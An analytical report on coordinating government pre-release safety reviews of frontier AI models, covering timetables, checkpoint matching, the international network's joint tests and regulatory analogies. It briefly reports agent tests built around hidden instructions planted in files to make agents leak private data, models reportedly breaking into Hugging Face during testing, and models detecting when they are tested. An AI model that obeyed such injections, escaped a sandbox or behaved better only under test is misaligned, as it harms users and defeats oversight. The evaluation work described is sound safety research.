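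A review's purpose matters more once governments try to recognise each other's results. A test on the American cyber benchmark would help the Commission assess one risk but give it almost no information about the others. The Commission could sensibly accept the cyber results and require more work on the rest. The July FRONTIER Act would have made this easier from the American side, because it called for companies' safety frameworks to draw on widely accepted international methods. But nobody outside China could take a completed Chinese filing as evidence that a model is safe, and the CAC wouldn't accept an American test in place of its political questions.

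A joint decision on release faces two kinds of obstacle. Britain makes no release decision that it could share. The July FRONTIER Act required a finding by the Commerce Secretary, and the European Commission must reach its own decisions, which EU judges can review, so neither the Secretary nor the Commission could easily promise to follow a foreign veto.

Even if new laws removed those barriers, the governments might still disagree. The July FRONTIER Act's test for safeguards was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. American officials would naturally count the profits and jobs from a successful American model. Europe would get fewer of those benefits but face much the same risks, so its officials could apply the same rule to the same evidence and reach the opposite conclusion. If China took part, its government would also gain a say over whether an American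 chatbot may discuss Tiananmen Square.

Governments with different purposes can still work together. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite deep disagreements on other matters. A difference in purpose is an obstacle only where it changes what a government would test or decide. For example, the CAC's political questions need not stop Chinese testers from comparing methods with foreign testers for assessing biological weapons risks.

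Unclear purposes may do more harm than different ones. If Rozenshtein is right that personality conflicts influenced the June letter, an ally could not tell how much of the ban was about safety. The July FRONTIER Act would have required every order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Such a requirement would let London and Brussels see Washington's basis for acting before they decided whether to follow, even if their goals still differed.

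## Whether review periods, tests and results can be matched

Suppose legislatures removed the legal obstacles, and the United States, Britain and the EU could each test every new frontier model for 30 days before release. Their officials would still need to agree on a calendar, which copy of the model to test, and when to believe one another's results. Most of this work is administrative, but it can determine whether a developer waits one month or more than five.

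### One model and three governments

A developer submits a finished model on day 1, and each government wants 30 days with it. The reviews could run in four ways.

| Arrangement | United States | Britain | EU | Reviews end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 | Day 90 |
| All at once | Days 1–30 | Days 1–30 | Days 1–30 | Day 30 |
| Ten-day American head start, partners keep 30 days | Days 1–30 | Days 11–40 | Days 11–40 | Day 40 |
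| Ten-day American head start, partners accept 20 days | Days 1–30 | Days 11–30 | Days 11–30 | Day 30 |

Simultaneous testing is quick and gives every government its full 30 days, but it removes the American head start, which is much of the reason the US review exists. If the US keeps a ten-day head start, either the developer waits until day 40 or the partners lose a third of their testing time.

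Under the order as the White House published it, allied testers who count as trusted partners would start after the American window closed, on day 31 if Washington used all 30 days. The reviews would then end on day 60 even if Britain and the EU tested together. But the order sets a window of "up to" 30 days, so Washington could give its partners access on day 11 and keep testing alongside them without amending it.

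The version with 20 days for partners is probably the easiest for Washington and developers to accept, since it delays nobody. Partners could recover some of the lost time if the Americans shared their early results on day 11, so that nobody had to repeat those tests.

Teams that test a model at the same time can slow each other down. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside evaluators often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on how much they can use it. If three teams split a capped connection evenly, tests that would take one team ten days would take thirty. To prevent that delay, the developer would have to set aside much more computing power for reviewers when it also wants that power for the launch.

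### When the clock stops or the model changes

A government can meet a 30-day review limit and still take much longer if it stops the clock while waiting for information. Suppose that on day 20 of its review, Britain asks how the developer filtered biology papers out of the training data, and stops the clock for the 12 days it waits for an answer. If the three governments test at the same time, Britain finishes on day 42 and the other two on day 30. If they test one after another, the last review ends on day 102.

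If each of the three governments pauses its review for 12 days, the sequential reviews end on day 126 and the simultaneous ones on day 42. Every pause delays the end of sequential reviews, but only the longest one matters when reviews run simultaneously. Governments could limit the delay by capping the total length of pauses and by sharing their questions, so that the developer answers each one once.

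The American order has no rule about pauses. An American reviewer who still lacks an answer on day 29 would have to finish without it, persuade the developer to wait, or hope that the Commerce Department steps in.

Changes to the model cause more trouble than pauses do, and a good review makes such changes more likely. Suppose testers find a way around the safeguards on day 18 and the developer retrains the model that day to fix the problem. All three governments would finish on day 48 if they started again, but they could still finish by day 30 if they repeated only the affected tests and needed ten days to do so.

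A flaw found late is a much bigger problem when reviews are sequential. If the EU finds one on day 75, the Americans and the British have already cleared a version that now has to be changed. Sending the new version through every review again would take until day 165, so the last reviewer would be under heavy pressure to overlook the problem. That pressure seems to me the best argument against sequential reviews, even for people who don't mind the 90 days.

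Governments would therefore need to agree in advance which changes restart the review period. A new filter outside the model might require only new tests of the safeguards, but further training could also change what the model can do. Even a filter can have side effects, as happened with the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June.

### Which models, and which version

Three governments can start their review periods together only if each thinks there is a model to review. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

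A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the EU's threshold, but mediocre at hacking would be subject to the EU's heaviest duties and not to the American review. A model trained with a tenth of that computing power, but mostly on hacking, might qualify for the American review. It would be subject to the EU's heaviest duties only if the European Commission designated it.

The triggers also work at different times. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, so it could book reviewers months ahead. Nobody can measure hacking skill until there is a model to test, so the American government may not know it wants a review until shortly before one should begin. Governments could use computing power to reserve a review date and measured capability to decide how thorough the review should be.

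Keeping the benchmark and threshold secret makes matching harder but not impossible. American officials could tell British officials that a model is covered without revealing either. Partners could then agree to review any model that at least one of them covers. This would mean more work, but reviewing only the models that every partner covers would leave out one that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

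The teams also need to test the same version. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and later ones may behave differently. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects public records of outside testing. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. According to these records, AISI received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, tested an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

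In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) explains that a review could start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is sufficiently similar to the one the developer releases. The post suggests that developers file a "hash" of each checkpoint, a short code computed from the model's exact parameters, with an auditor. If the British and American teams' hashes match, the teams almost certainly tested the same parameters, and neither has to show them to the other.

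annawang proposes this for a waiting period before companies use a model internally, but it would suit government reviews too. Its weakness is that the smallest change to the parameters produces a completely different hash. It can show that two checkpoints differ but not whether the difference matters, so somebody still has to judge what counts as "sufficiently similar". A hash of the parameters also doesn't cover filters and other safeguards that run outside the model.

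### Access, theft and secret tests

Two teams with the same checkpoint can still reach different conclusions if one has better access. A tester who can only send questions and read the answers may miss what a tester who can examine the model's internal workings would find. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that question-and-answer access is not enough for many rigorous audits. If American testers saw the internals and British testers did not, a British finding of "no problem" would be weaker evidence than an American one, and both governments would need to know why.

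Deeper access increases the risk of theft. Giving each government its own copy of the parameters would create three more places where they could be stolen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details in even one country's federal systems could attract attackers. The developer could instead keep the model on its own servers and let all three teams connect to it, but it might then be able to see the test questions, which is unacceptable if the test is classified.

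A secure site that neither the developer nor a foreign government fully controls would solve part of this problem. The site would also have to keep the model from breaking out. Axios reports that in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. If three governments ran realistic cyberattack tests, each would need its own precautions against that.

Governments don't have to share every test to compare results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding details such as biological or cyber datasets and techniques for getting around safeguards. For example, American and British testers could both run the same public set of cyber tasks and keep their most realistic tasks secret. Matching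 scores on the public set would give each side some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust the other's secret results.

### What the joint tests have shown

In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both teams looked at biology, cyberattacks and software development. But they largely ran separate tests and pooled the findings, which broadened the testing more than it verified either team's results.

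The American institute has since become CAISI, and it and AISI have continued to test some of the same models. Records collected by miclchen show that both examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. CAISI had one week and AISI had three working days. That is roughly a shared review window, though a very short one set by the developer. It may not happen again soon, since *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports from September that AISI would not get the two companies' new models.

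Most of the evidence on comparing results comes from a larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The most recent, from July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The United States is not listed as a participant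 in either exercise after the pilot.

Singapore led the half of the July 2025 exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people who knew each language then graded it again.

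The two agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their highest pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%. The best rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversation reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different.

The disagreement among the graders matters more for governments that want to compare results. One automated grader disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of its verdicts and the other on about 28%, and in most languages the automated graders were more lenient. If the first grader had been too lenient in every disagreement, an agent that deserved a 40% pass rate would have scored 63%. A government that relied on automated grading and one that relied on people could therefore report very different results for the same behaviour. Adan and colleagues note that the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu,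 Hindi and Kiswahili.

The definition of a pass also affected the scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the full report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), counted refusing an innocent request as a failure. Under that definition, an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests and fail all the innocent ones. An official who cared only about misuse might have called that agent very safe.

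### The cyber tests

AISI led the other half of the exercise, on cyberattacks. Testers from AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. InterCode has 79 tasks, which were much easier for the models. Although the United States didn't take part, the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

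All three teams began with the same settings. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Then they changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions had no significant effect. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, clearly worsened the results of one of the two models but not the other. The choice of benchmark mattered most, which is fairly encouraging because governments can agree on a benchmark more easily than on dozens of small settings. But the teams tested only two models, and participants in the network's earlier exercises found that small changes in method could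 alter results a great deal.

Results also depend on how governments count repeated attempts. Seah and colleagues report that, over ten attempts, one model had both successes and failures on 57% of the InterCode tasks, and the other model did on 49%. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 30% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. One government could report a 30% success rate, while another could report a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both would be right, but the 97% matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

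The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed. AISI thinks these faults may have made the models look less capable than they were, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety review. If one government's test computers had more faults than another's, the same model could pass in one country and fail in the other.

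These exercises show that institutes can run the same tests together and find out why their results differ, but not that governments would reach the same verdict independently. No two institutes separately reviewed an unreleased model and then compared their conclusions in any of these exercises, and no release depended on the outcome.

The work was also unevenly spread. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them. Some institutes may have been content to specialise, and the public records may be incomplete. Still, a government that has never run a test will struggle to judge whether someone else ran one properly.

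The network has since worked on common testing methods. In December 2025 CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego at which members reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Members completed their first guidance on best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model to perform at its best, and record what happened during a test.

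The guidance is for independent evaluators and doesn't oblige any government to use it. But it builds on a NIST document, which should make it easier for American officials to accept. The United States also belongs to the network, although it didn't sign the Paris Declaration. If the Paris signatories want their common reporting format to include American results, the network is the obvious place to work on it. The network's next topic is agents, where the graders often disagreed.

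### Accepting another government's result

Matching every rule would take years, so some people prefer functional equivalence, which means accepting a partner's different rules if they produce the same outcome. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) draws this idea from a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies. The main example is transparency. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, emphasises oversight by officials, while ASEAN, the South-East Asian group, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turbov argues that all four let people examine, contest and correct decisions made with AI.

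I doubt the four are as close as Turbov suggests, because someone who knows that an AI system refused them a loan may still have no way to contest the refusal. Equivalence has to be tested case by case. The American review and the EU's rules make a good test because they have different aims. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the American tests as cybersecurity assessments, while the EU wants developers to deal with several kinds of large-scale risk.

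The two systems are most nearly equivalent for a model that is very good at hacking and large enough to meet the EU's threshold. They are not equivalent for a model whose only danger is in biology, because the American review need not cover it.

The hardest case is a hacking model that the developer at first gives only to American banks and power companies. The US government could reasonably call that a success, because the defenders it is responsible for get a head start. A European hospital with the same software flaws gets no head start. The US and a European government could therefore run the same tests, get the same scores and still disagree about whether the review had worked, because they want to protect different people.

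Functional equivalence is therefore more useful for measurements than for decisions. Britain can accept an American measurement of a model's hacking skill without accepting American priorities. It would need to know which checkpoint the Americans tested, what access they had, which settings they used, how many attempts they allowed and how they graded the results. It would also want the logs and the right to rerun some of the tests.

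Suppose the Americans ran 200 tasks and the model succeeded on 60% of them, and Britain then repeated a random 20. With so few tasks, chance could move the British figure by about 20 percentage points in either direction. A result of 55% would be reassuring, while 20% would suggest something had gone wrong. The check would take about a tenth of the work and would catch a large error but not a small one. Comparing the logs task by task would reveal more.

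Recognition also requires confidence in the people who ran the test. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) notes that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. Foreign officials therefore have less evidence for judging its tests, and they would have more trouble explaining to their parliament why they had relied on CAISI. The tests may still be right, and London could still receive results privately.

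Partners would also need to agree on which findings are serious enough to act on. A model that breaks into a simulated power station once in ten attempts might alarm one government but be acceptable to another. Partners could follow the EU's rules on incidents, which set deadlines by severity. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reviewers could promise to warn one another within two days if a model completes a whole attack on simulated critical infrastructure unaided, and save weaker findings for the final report.

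Governments will still sometimes disagree, and hiding this would be a mistake. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about independent evaluators working inside AI companies. It asks the companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. The same practice would help governments, because when two competent teams disagree, it often means that the test is unclear or the risk is hard to measure.

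### Whether 30 days is long enough

Thirty days is long by recent standards. Most of the precisely dated test periods that miclchen collected for models released since 2025 lasted about a week or two. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks, one of the longest on record. Many companies don't publish these figures, so the list may not be typical.

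Short review periods have already affected the results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Some evaluators told Axios that their testing time has shrunk from weeks to days.

Thirty days looks much less generous when compared with what evaluators recommend. The EU's code of practice, as miclchen quotes it, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need at least that long. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American window just meets that minimum if there are no public holidays and the testers have full access from the first day. Partners who accepted 20 calendar days after an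 American head start would have only 14 or 15 weekdays.

More capable models are also harder to test. They do so well on existing cyber benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish between them, so evaluators have to build new benchmarks. EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a realistic test might require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Some models detect when someone is testing them, so testers need time to check whether a model would behave as well outside the test. No government can do all this within 30 days unless it has built the tests beforehand.

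According to UK AISI, France's national evaluation institute suggests that evaluators with limited time decide which results would change the next step, run light tests first, and go deeper only where they find a warning sign. Three governments could spend the first week on the same quick tests and then divide the difficult areas among themselves. Thirty days would then probably be enough for well-prepared testers to review a familiar kind of model. A model with unfamiliar abilities would take longer, so governments would need an agreed way to extend the review, up to a fixed limit.

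The reviews could also start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) discusses Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. If developers adopted a 60-day wait and gave reviewers access from the start, three simultaneous 30-day reviews would finish with 30 days left for stopped clocks and new versions. With a 14-day wait, the reviews would end 16 days after the wait did.

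## How drug, merger and aircraft regulators coordinate

New cancer drugs, large mergers and new airliners often need clearance in more than one country, and governments already review some of them at about the same time. Each country's regulators have their own laws, deadlines and confidential information, but they have found ways to work together, some of them decades old. Reviews of frontier AI models could borrow these methods.

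### Cancer drugs and Project Orbis

A drug company needs approval from a country's regulator before it can sell a new drug there. Companies usually apply first to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pazdur (2025), in *Reflections on 25 Years of Global Oncology*, recalls that smaller regulators, such as Canada's and Australia's, received the same applications months or years later, or never. Pazdur, who then directed the FDA's cancer centre, set up Project Orbis with those two countries in May 2019 to close the gap. Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Israel joined later, and the FDA's *Project Orbis* page now also lists Japan.

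According to Health Canada's *Project Orbis*, the FDA or the company proposes a drug, the FDA asks its partners whether they are interested and have time, and the company chooses how many of them to include. What the regulators share depends on when the company applies to each partner.

1. Type A: within 30 days of applying to the FDA. The regulators share their reviews, exchange the questions they have for the company and discuss the drug together.
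2. Type B: more than 30 days after applying to the FDA. The partner receives the FDA's reports and can join some of the meetings.
3. Type C: after the FDA has approved the drug. The FDA sends its finished review, and there is no joint work.

Each regulator makes its own decision under its own laws, so one may reject a drug that another approves. Pazdur stresses that the FDA still does its entire review itself. Under Orbis, regulators therefore only share results and overlap their review periods. Under the June order as published, allied AI testers would be in much the same position as a Type C partner.

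Companies submitted 60 applications through Project Orbis in its first year. *Project Orbis* (2020), an article in Clinical Cancer Research, reported a median gap of 0.6 months between applying to the FDA and applying to a partner regulator. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partners.

The best comparison comes from Switzerland. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 Orbis applications with 41 other cancer drug applications from the same two years. Companies submitted the Orbis applications a median of 33 days after applying to the FDA, against 168 days for the others. The Swiss regulator reviewed the Orbis applications in a median of 235.5 days, against 314 for the others. Adding these medians is a rough method, but it suggests that Orbis brought Swiss decisions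 forward by about seven months. Nearly two thirds of that came from companies applying earlier, and the rest from faster reviews.

Orbis had less effect on whether the two regulators agreed. They reached the same decision on 81% of the Orbis applications and 76% of the others. If they had disagreed on one more of the 26 Orbis applications, the Orbis figure would have been 77%.

*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports that Orbis also shortened the submission gap by 395 days in Australia and 165 days in Canada. But Orbis reviews took 23 days longer in Australia and 50 days longer in Brazil than reviews of other cancer drugs. Type C, the type of Orbis review that involves the least collaboration, is the most common.

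Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs*, are more sceptical. In 2020 Canada approved Orbis drugs a median of 49 days after the FDA did, but by 2023 the lag had grown to 235 days. Britain's lag shrank from 178 days in 2021 to 145 in 2023. The study doesn't establish why Canada fell behind. Pazdur mentions that many agencies lack the staff to keep up, so they wait for the FDA's finished review. The same could easily happen to AI testers, even if Washington offered them access from the first day.

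Approval also doesn't guarantee that patients get a drug. Only six of the 18 drug approvals that Britain had granted through Orbis led to routine availability in England, where the health service must first agree to pay.

The Access Consortium, which does not include the United States, divides the work more thoroughly. Its members, the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, split an application between them. Usually one agency reviews each of the main scientific parts, the others check its work, and every country then makes its own decision. Skerritt and colleagues count 60 new drugs approved this way by the end of 2023. Medium-sized partners can evidently share work without the United States, although regulators found this method too slow for the COVID-19 pandemic.

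Britain's drug regulator can approve some drugs within 60 days by relying on a trusted foreign regulator's approval. But this route excludes drugs whose active substance is the first of its kind. A frontier model with a new ability is more like those drugs than familiar ones, so relying on foreign reviews may work worst for the models that governments most want to review.

Drug regulators also have two advantages over AI testers. They mostly assess the same trial results, which the company collects and sends to all of them, while AI testers usually run their own tests on the model. Drug regulators also have more time, since a company can apply to a partner 30 days late and still qualify for Type A, while the American AI review allows only 30 days in total.

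### Two merger reviews at once

Merger officials work to deadlines closer to those for AI. When two large companies want to merge, American and European officials may both need to check whether the deal would harm competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains that the American waiting period lets officials decide whether to challenge a deal before the companies combine, because a completed merger is hard to undo. Testing an open-weight model before release makes sense for a similar reason.

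The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department share the job of reviewing mergers in the United States. The first waiting period is normally 30 days, according to the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*. If officials still have concerns, they send a "second request" for information and get another 30 days once the companies have supplied it. The European Commission's first phase lasts 25 working days, according to its *Mergers procedures*. An in-depth second phase lasts 90 working days, with possible extensions, and the companies may not complete the merger until the Commission clears it.

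If merging companies notify the American and European regulators on the same day, the American waiting period ends after 30 days and the European first phase after about 35, assuming no public holidays. Most reviews end at this stage, including more than 90% of the EU's. The timetables can diverge in harder cases, because the American deadline then depends on how quickly the companies answer the regulator's questions.

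The official periods leave out some of the work. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the Commission tends to do much of its review in talks before the companies formally notify it of a deal, because complicated deals get the same deadline as simple ones. AI reviewers with a fixed 30-day deadline would be tempted to do the same. Early talks could improve the tests, but they would make the official period a poor measure of how long a developer spends on a review.

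American and European merger regulators did not have to adopt each other's deadlines to coordinate their reviews. The Department of Justice's *FAQs on the US-EU Merger Working Group's Best Practices on Cooperation* describes the process. Officials contact each other promptly when they learn of a deal that both must review, and try to agree on a provisional timetable for talks. They consult before the main decisions, such as when the Americans plan to send a second request or either side plans to try to block the deal. Companies help by timing their notifications so that these decisions fall close enough together for the officials to talk first.

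Officials generally can't give a foreign agency a company's confidential documents unless the company signs a waiver. The FTC and the Justice Department have written a model waiver for almost all civil cases, which saves negotiating each one. Companies may refuse, but the Justice Department describes waivers as routine. A company that needs approval from two agencies benefits if both see the same evidence and ask for compatible changes to the deal. A waiver can exclude advice from in-house lawyers that American law protects but European law does not.

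AI developers could sign a similar waiver, a standard letter allowing CAISI to show AISI its test results and its correspondence with the developer. Orbis already uses a template for such letters, with a separate authorisation for each agency. But a developer can waive confidentiality only for its own secrets, so the letter would not cover the classified benchmark, which belongs to the US government.

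### When the merger officials disagreed

In October 2000 General Electric (GE), a leading maker of jet engines, announced that it would buy Honeywell, which made smaller engines and cockpit electronics. Majoras (2001), a senior Justice Department official who worked on the case, describes the review in *GE-Honeywell*. Over five months her colleagues interviewed more than 75 witnesses, several of them jointly with the European team. On 2 May 2001 the department agreed to let the merger go ahead if GE sold Honeywell's helicopter engine business and licensed a new competitor to repair some of Honeywell's engines. Canada decided two weeks later not to challenge the deal (Patterson and Shapiro 2002, *Transatlantic Divergence in GE/Honeywell*), but the European Commission blocked it on 3 July.

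American and European officials had much of the same evidence but drew different conclusions. GE held 65% of outstanding orders for large jet engines, which the Commission took as a sign of dominance. The Americans replied that this figure depended on a single contract to supply engines for Boeing's 737, and that GE's share without it was 44%. The Commission also expected GE to sell engines and Honeywell equipment as a discounted package until rivals could no longer cover their costs. The Americans thought the discounts would benefit customers and doubted that rivals would leave the market.

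The European Commission (2001) considered GE's proposed concessions insufficient. James (2001) wrote in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James on the EU's Decision* that the two sides had apparently reached "different results from similar assessments" of the markets. An EU court upheld the ban in 2005 but found that the Commission had not proved its argument about packages.

Europe's decision to block GE's purchase of Honeywell ended the merger everywhere, because the companies couldn't merge in the United States alone. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can launch it in the United States and not in Europe, so governments can reach different decisions without overruling each other. An open-weight model released in one country is available everywhere, so the most permissive government would decide the outcome for all of them, whereas the strictest did in the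 GE case.

American and European officials kept cooperating after the quarrel. They issued their first best practices for working together on merger reviews in 2002, the year after the ban, and have since revised them.

### Aircraft certificates and the 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators rely on each other more than drug or merger regulators do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies those of Airbus. Each must also approve the other's aircraft for its own market, but it usually "validates" the original certification without repeating all of it. AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reports that the two agencies agreed in September 2017 to accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement.

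The second agency's level of scrutiny depends on the risk. According to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, some approvals by one agency count automatically in the other's system, while others still need validation. An annex to the agreement, which the FAA publishes, also lets the two agencies certify a product jointly.

This trust took years to build. Before the United States and the EU signed their safety agreement in 2008, the FAA audited EASA and made a follow-up visit a year later. American officials also asked to follow some certification projects as a trial. AISI and CAISI have tested the same models, but there is no public sign that either has audited the other in this way.

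The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of relying on another regulator's work. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA then validated it. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In October 2019 an international panel of experts convened by the FAA reported that information about the MCAS software had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. As a result, FAA staff had not recognised how much the software mattered. When EASA validated the American certificate, it was relying in part on what Boeing had told the FAA.

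Foreign regulators normally follow the regulator that certified an aircraft. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA grounded it on 12 March, before the FAA did on 13 March. EASA then reviewed the redesigned aircraft and conducted its own test flights. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021 with some extra conditions, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

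The FAA and EASA still accept each other's certificates. The FAA's *U.S. - European Union Safety Agreement* page lists a joint "enhancement roadmap" from February 2023. But EASA could protect European passengers only because it had kept the power to ground an aircraft it had already approved. If Britain accepted an American test of an AI model and the test was wrong, AISI could only ask the developer to withdraw the model. The mistake might also be harder to notice, since a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack may leave little trace.

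A government that accepts another's AI test results should therefore ask who did the testing. If American officials relied on a developer's own tests, a British official who accepted their conclusion would also be trusting the developer, perhaps without knowing it.

### Four conditions for coordinated review

Drug, merger and aircraft regulators rely on their foreign counterparts to very different degrees, but all work under four conditions that frontier model review only partly meets.

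| Condition | Cancer drugs | Mergers | Aircraft | Frontier models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory powers | No sale without approval | No completion during the US wait or before EU clearance | No airline service without certification | Uneven, and weak before release |
| Settled test methods | Clinical trials | Shared economic methods, some differences in theory | Detailed design standards | Still at an early stage |
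| Confidentiality agreements | Between agencies, with a letter from the company | Waivers from the companies | Exchange of information under the safety agreement | Some, with no public standard form |
| Separate final decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Regulators' statutory powers give companies a reason to want them to coordinate. Joining Orbis is voluntary, but a company can't sell a drug in Canada without Canadian approval, so it gains if Canadian and American reviewers work together. An American AI developer doesn't need Britain's approval, so a joint review is mostly extra work for it. Governments other than those of the United States and China mostly lack the power to block a release, so they can't give developers that reason to want coordination.

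Test methods for frontier models are not settled, as disagreements between graders in the international network's exercises showed. Merger officials can tolerate some theoretical differences because most deals are harmless and never reach an in-depth review. AI reviewers will probably see a higher share of hard cases because they examine only the most capable models.

Confidentiality is probably the easiest gap to close, at least for unclassified results. A standard waiver would not require a new law or a better test, provided the unpublished American framework allows those results to be shared. Pazdur warns that arranging confidentiality commitments among eight partner agencies could take time.

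Final decisions in frontier model review are already separate, since no government has agreed to follow another's. Even aircraft regulators, who trust each other most, have kept the right to reject each other's decisions. The closest equivalent to a joint release decision is in the EU, where 27 countries let the Commission rule on large mergers and EASA certify aircraft. Those countries also share a parliament and a court, which nobody is proposing for AI.

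## Whether partners can count on access to American models

No British law obliges an American developer to share a model, so British testers depend on the goodwill of the developer and, increasingly, of the US government. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and in September it asked developers to keep new models from Britain's testers, both times at short notice.

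### How other countries took the June order

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the June cut-off "another wake-up call … for Europe". Kerry, who quotes her, writes that foreign diplomats had already complained to him that Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared Mythos with defenders, began with American participants only. After the Snowden leaks, the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Such distrust can therefore last for years and lead to court rulings that later administrations cannot easily undo.

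*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. It predicts that governments will respond by building their own models or relying more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian that month but, according to RUSI, did not discuss the order.

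*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims that the market responded within a day. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as available across borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The paper says that none of this was a coincidence.

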